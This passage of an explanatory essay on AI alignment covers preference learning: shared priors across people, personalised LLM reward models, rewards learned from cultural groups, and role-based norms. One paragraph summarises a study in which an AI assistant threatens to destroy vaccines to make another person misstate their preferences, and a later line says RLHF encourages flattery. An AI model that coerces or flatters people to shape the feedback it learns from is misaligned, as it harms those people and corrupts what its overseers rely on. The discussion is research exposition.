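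A machine this cautious about snacks would leave out the peanuts, and it might leave out anything else that a few people strongly disliked. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a short talk on the work, describes detection as the method's main use, because a wide spread is a reason to look at the data more closely.

A wide spread could come from 100 people with fixed but different tastes, or from 100 people who all change their minds from day to day. The observer can tell the two cases apart by recording who made each choice.

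### A shared prior with individual departures

If each choice is labelled with the person who made it, an observer could fit a separate reward for each person, but most people would have too few choices for a good estimate. A compromise is to treat each person's reward as a draw from a shared distribution. Everyone's choices help to estimate the distribution, which then serves as the prior for each individual. Multi-task IRL estimates many rewards together in this way. Meta-IRL uses data from past people or tasks to train a method that can learn a new reward from very few demonstrations.

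For example, suppose the observer has learned that 60 per cent of people value peanuts at 1 and 40 per cent value them at −10, and a new colleague joins the office. Before she chooses anything, the expected value of peanuts for her is −3.4, so the observer shouldn't give her any. If she follows softmax choice with a noise scale of 1, turning peanuts down once raises the probability that she is in the second group from 40 to 71 per cent. Taking them once lowers it to almost 0, because someone who values peanuts at −10 would almost never take them. The observer can infer this much from one choice only because earlier colleagues had already revealed the two groups.

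The prior's shape should match how preferences vary between people. A bell curve centred on −3.4 would imply that most people moderately dislike peanuts, but nobody in this office moderately dislikes them. The prior also has to be wide enough, because if the observer assumes that everyone is much like Ana, it will take many refusals to change the estimate for Ben.

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an unusual reason to assume that people are similar. Its example resembles the paperclips and staples game, but with two types of vaccine and two people, each with their own θ and their own AI assistant. An assistant can again make 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other person misstates what they want, which would change what that person's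 assistant learns.

If the assistant assumes that both people have nearly the same θ, the other person's honest choice becomes evidence about its own user. When the two people prefer different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other is below it. If the two values are also within 1/18 of each other, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Making 50 of each type is best in that range, so the assistant knows that it should do so. It would lose this information by making a threat.

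Ward and colleagues think the assumption is generally realistic, but acknowledge that it may be false and could then cause coordination failures. They also point out that an assistant with this prior might have a reason to interrogate the other person.

### Reward models for one person

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models, where people disagree about how long, formal or cautious an answer should be. One approach is to learn a small set of basic reward functions from everyone and describe each person by how much weight they give to each:

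reward for this person = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Learning a new person's preferences then means estimating only a few weights instead of a whole reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a probability distribution for each new user from a small set of their choices and derives the weights from it, without retraining the basic rewards. This works only if some mixture of the basic rewards describes the new user's preferences. If nobody in the training data cared about allergies, there may be no basic reward that responds to them.

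*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to a new person from a few examples. It was tested on two datasets with very different amounts of data per person. One, PRISM, contains people's conversations with language models and their opinions of the responses. After the researchers removed people with very little data, it had 1,287 people with an average of 6 conversations each. The other dataset has only 40 people, but about 3,750 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from each.

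The researchers set aside half the people in each dataset as unseen users and used their data only after the model's main training. This is an appropriate test of whether a reward carries over to new people, but in the Reddit data it covers only 20 people. The unseen users also come from the same pool as everyone else, so good results would not show that the method works for kinds of people not represented in that pool.

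A few choices can easily give the wrong idea of someone's preferences. If someone picks short answers 73 per cent of the time, there is about a 20 per cent chance that they will pick three or fewer in six comparisons, and so appear to have no preference or the opposite one. A shared prior reduces this problem by pulling the estimate towards what is common, which helps typical people more than unusual ones.

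The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to show it a user's past choices, or a summary of them, along with each new pair of responses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this can be improved on. Its method also adjusts a small part of the network for each user while the model is in use. The paper measures success by how often the model gives the higher reward to the response the user chose, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

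The users in its three benchmarks are all artificial. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 have constructed users who care about different qualities in a response, while PersonalLLM simulates each user with a different combination of existing reward models. Every PersonalLLM user is therefore a mixture of basic rewards, though real people may not be, which gives an advantage on that benchmark to a method that describes people as such mixtures.

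*PerSPL* (2026) supplements each person's few choices with a large pool of unrated responses. The model guesses whether each user would like each response, then trains on those guesses as well as the real choices. The same response can count as good for one user and bad for another. Comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant, so the method centres each pair's scores on their mean. Training on guesses could reinforce an early mistake about someone. If the model wrongly infers at first that Ben likes peanuts, its guesses about unrated snacks will repeat that mistake.

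Better estimates of each person's preferences would prevent the mistake with Ben's peanuts, but they wouldn't determine what a machine should do when it has to make one choice for everybody.

### Learning how generous a group is

Some researchers have tried learning a separate reward for each cultural group, as a compromise between one reward for everyone and one for each person. The University of Washington (2025) motivated its study of this approach by noting that values differ across cultures, so an AI system trained on the whole internet won't suit everyone equally well.

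Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to be more generous, because earlier research had found Latino Americans to be more collectivist on average. Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs make onion soup in neighbouring kitchens. One chef has to walk much further to get onions. The other can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

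Each participant played three one-minute rounds with a partner, not knowing it was a computer program. In the first round, the participant had the easier kitchen and the program called for help. Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

The researchers then applied maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network as the reward function, to 2,958 recordings of what participants did after picking up an onion in that round. The network's inputs were 18 numbers describing the game, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion. The rewards learned for both groups assigned a high value to having onions in one's own pot. With that value scaled to 1, the value of the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

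The learned rewards also worked in six kitchens with different layouts. In each, the reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the one learned from White participants did.

In a harder test, the researchers applied the rewards to a different task. An agent has some money, occasional pay and unpredictable expenses. At each of 100 steps, it can keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "the other chef has an onion" with "the other agent has money", and "onions in my pot" with "I have money", keeping the values of 0.27, 0.08 and 1. They also added a penalty for running out of money. The agent trained with the Latino group's values donated more often than the one trained with the White group's values.

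This shows that a reward can carry over to a task that looks quite different, but the researchers did the hardest part themselves by deciding that onions correspond to money. The two agents then differed only in how much they valued the other agent having money, so predictably the one with the higher value gave more away. The researchers didn't test whether Latino and White people would differ in the donation task. They suggest this as future work, and mention that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local tradition of giving.

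The group averages also leave out most of the differences between participants. The standard deviations were 0.28 for the Latino group and 0.21 for the White group, both larger than the averages themselves. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in generosity, and that the groups differed by 0.4 standard deviations. If generosity followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would be more generous than a randomly chosen White participant only about 61 per cent of the time. An agent that predicted an individual's behaviour from the group's reward would often be wrong.

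Generosity was also related to gender and political leaning, and the groups differed in both. For example, 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Recent experience affected generosity too. In the second round, participants had the harder kitchen, and half of them had a partner who helped. Those who received help gave away more in the third round than in the first, while the others gave about the same in both. A reward learned from the first round treats generosity as fixed, although a minute with a helpful partner increased it.

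Oliveira and colleagues also warn that an agent could pick up a group's prejudices the same way it picks up the group's generosity, and they propose filtering what such agents learn and do. Someone would have to decide what to filter out, and they couldn't determine that from the group's average behaviour.

### Norms for a role

An assistant that orders food for an office could follow the norm that most people would expect of anyone with that job and ask about allergies first. It wouldn't need to know whether peanuts are good on average. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone affected has negotiated, instead of maximising anyone's preferences or an average of them.

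They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, despite its name. Developers usually ask raters which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would personally enjoy, so the answers are judgments about how well a response meets a standard. If so, it is a mistake to treat the reward model as an estimate of someone's personal preferences, and raters may disagree because some understand the standard better than others.

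This affects how to combine their answers. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a chatbot trained by counting everyone equally will use it. It might be better to give more weight to the people it insults, who are likely to know more about the harm. Similarly, if most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that copies stories from copyrighted books, that is good evidence about what users enjoy, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

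Even one person's preferences are an awkward target, because they change over time and may adapt to bad circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aiming for the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant doesn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, lets people's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on a user's behalf. It still has to learn what each user wants, but separately from learning how to help.

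They think negotiated norms are more practical for society as a whole than adding up preferences. People can agree that self-driving cars must follow the rules of the road without agreeing on a scale for comparing everyone's happiness. Norms also require less computation, since a machine has to obey a limited set of rules instead of inferring what billions of people want. Few companies or governments would have reason to build a machine that served all of humanity impartially, but even self-interested parties can gain from rules that prevent conflict.

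People may not agree on the norms either. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that no list of values would satisfy even experts such as moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists. It also criticises RLHF for relying on raters who may be swayed by a response's confidence or formatting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, even if no such negotiation takes place. People can use different machines where a machine hardly affects anyone but its user. For machines that do affect others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

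Appealing to hypothetical agreement brings back some of the difficulties of inferring preferences. To work out what Ana and Ben would agree to, a machine needs the fact that Ben is allergic, a rough estimate of how much Ana would mind giving up peanuts, and some standard for what makes an agreement fair. But it may need much less detail about their preferences, because almost any reasonable estimate of them leads to a rule against ordering only peanuts.

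Later work has mostly developed the proposal. *Position* (2026) shares the objection to training on a single target, and blames RLHF for averaging away contested judgments and encouraging models to flatter people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) accepts that fair deliberation among everyone affected would take too many resources for most decisions, and proposes less demanding ways to approximate its outcome. Estimating total benefit is one of the aims the paper considers, and its approximations may still have to do this, which would require comparing different people's gains.

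There is little practical evidence so far. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) identifies only one earlier theoretical model of this kind of agreement for AI and one earlier attempt to implement it. Its own system represents the reasons each individual could give for or against an action, and how strongly the action affects what they value, so it needs a source for that information.

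Companies already write norms for their models' roles. OpenAI calls its norms the Model Spec, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within boundaries it sets, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. It also wants models to use their understanding of people's intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), earlier conversations and memories can be evidence of a user's preferences.

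This resembles the ideal of a good assistant, although OpenAI wrote the norms itself, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. Relying on instructions also avoids one problem with pooling, because Ana's request for peanuts is evidence about Ana. But if she asks for peanuts for the whole office, her request contains no information about Ben. The assistant would need other parts of the Spec, such as its guidance on considering the people an action affects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.
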